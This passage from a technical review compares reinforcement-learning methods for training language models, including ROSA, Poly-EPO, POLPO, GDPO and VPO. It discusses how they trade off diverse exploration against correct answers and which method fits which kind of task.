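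Orney and colleagues published before ROSA and don't reply to the objection, but they defend giving credit to wrong answers. A model that tries a faster algorithm may fail its tests at first, and they argue that it should keep refining the idea instead of returning to a slow but familiar method. They also show that adding a bonus to the reward, instead of multiplying the two, makes this kind of exploration harder as the model improves. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the largest possible bonus is 0.5, a wrong answer can never have a positive advantage once the model is right more than half the time, though it still can under Poly-EPO.

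This is a good argument for rewarding variety early in training, but it doesn't answer the objection about the final policy. If the incentive to explore persists as accuracy rises, the incentive to give some wrong answers persists too. As future work, Hamid and colleagues suggest emphasising exploration early and success later. Their triangle results fit the concern, since Poly-PPO found many more different triangles than PPO but fewer valid ones. But in the room games, it usually matched or beat the baselines on both average success and coverage.

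ROSA can also give a higher score to a more varied policy that makes more mistakes. Suppose one reward function accepts only A, another accepts only B, and both are equally likely. With two samples, a policy that always gives A scores 0.50, while a policy that gives A and B 45% of the time each and the wrong answer, C, 10% of the time scores about 0.70. Unlike with a diversity bonus, though, moving probability from C to A or B always raises the score, so ROSA's best policy never gives C. But the developer has to supply a distribution of reward functions, while a diversity bonus needs only a way to tell answers apart.

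### Choosing a method for the task

When a user needs only one answer and every requirement can be met at once, POLPO fits best if the requirements are pass-or-fail checks. GDPO is more natural for a few graded rewards with different scales, but its results against GRPO are mixed, so it is worth testing on the actual task. Neither method trains the model to offer alternative answers.

Poly-EPO suits a problem with one measure of success and several ways to succeed, such as a mathematics question that a user will attempt many times. Unlike VPO, it can distinguish two correct proofs that use different ideas, but it gives no extra credit for covering different trade-offs between objectives.

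VPO is designed for requirements that conflict or that the model cannot yet meet at the same time. If the model can write only two partial programs, each passing a different test, VPO rewards a rollout that contains both, whereas POLPO learns nothing from them. Once a program passes every test, POLPO can learn from it immediately, but VPO stops rewarding alternatives to it.

Neither the POLPO paper nor the VPO paper tests the other's method. Their published scores are not comparable because the coding experiments use different models and problems. POLPO's coding scores also come from one answer per problem, while VPO's main advantage appears over many. Training both on the same programming problems and measuring pass@1 and pass@k would show whether POLPO's better single answers come with less variety, and how many attempts VPO needs to match POLPO.
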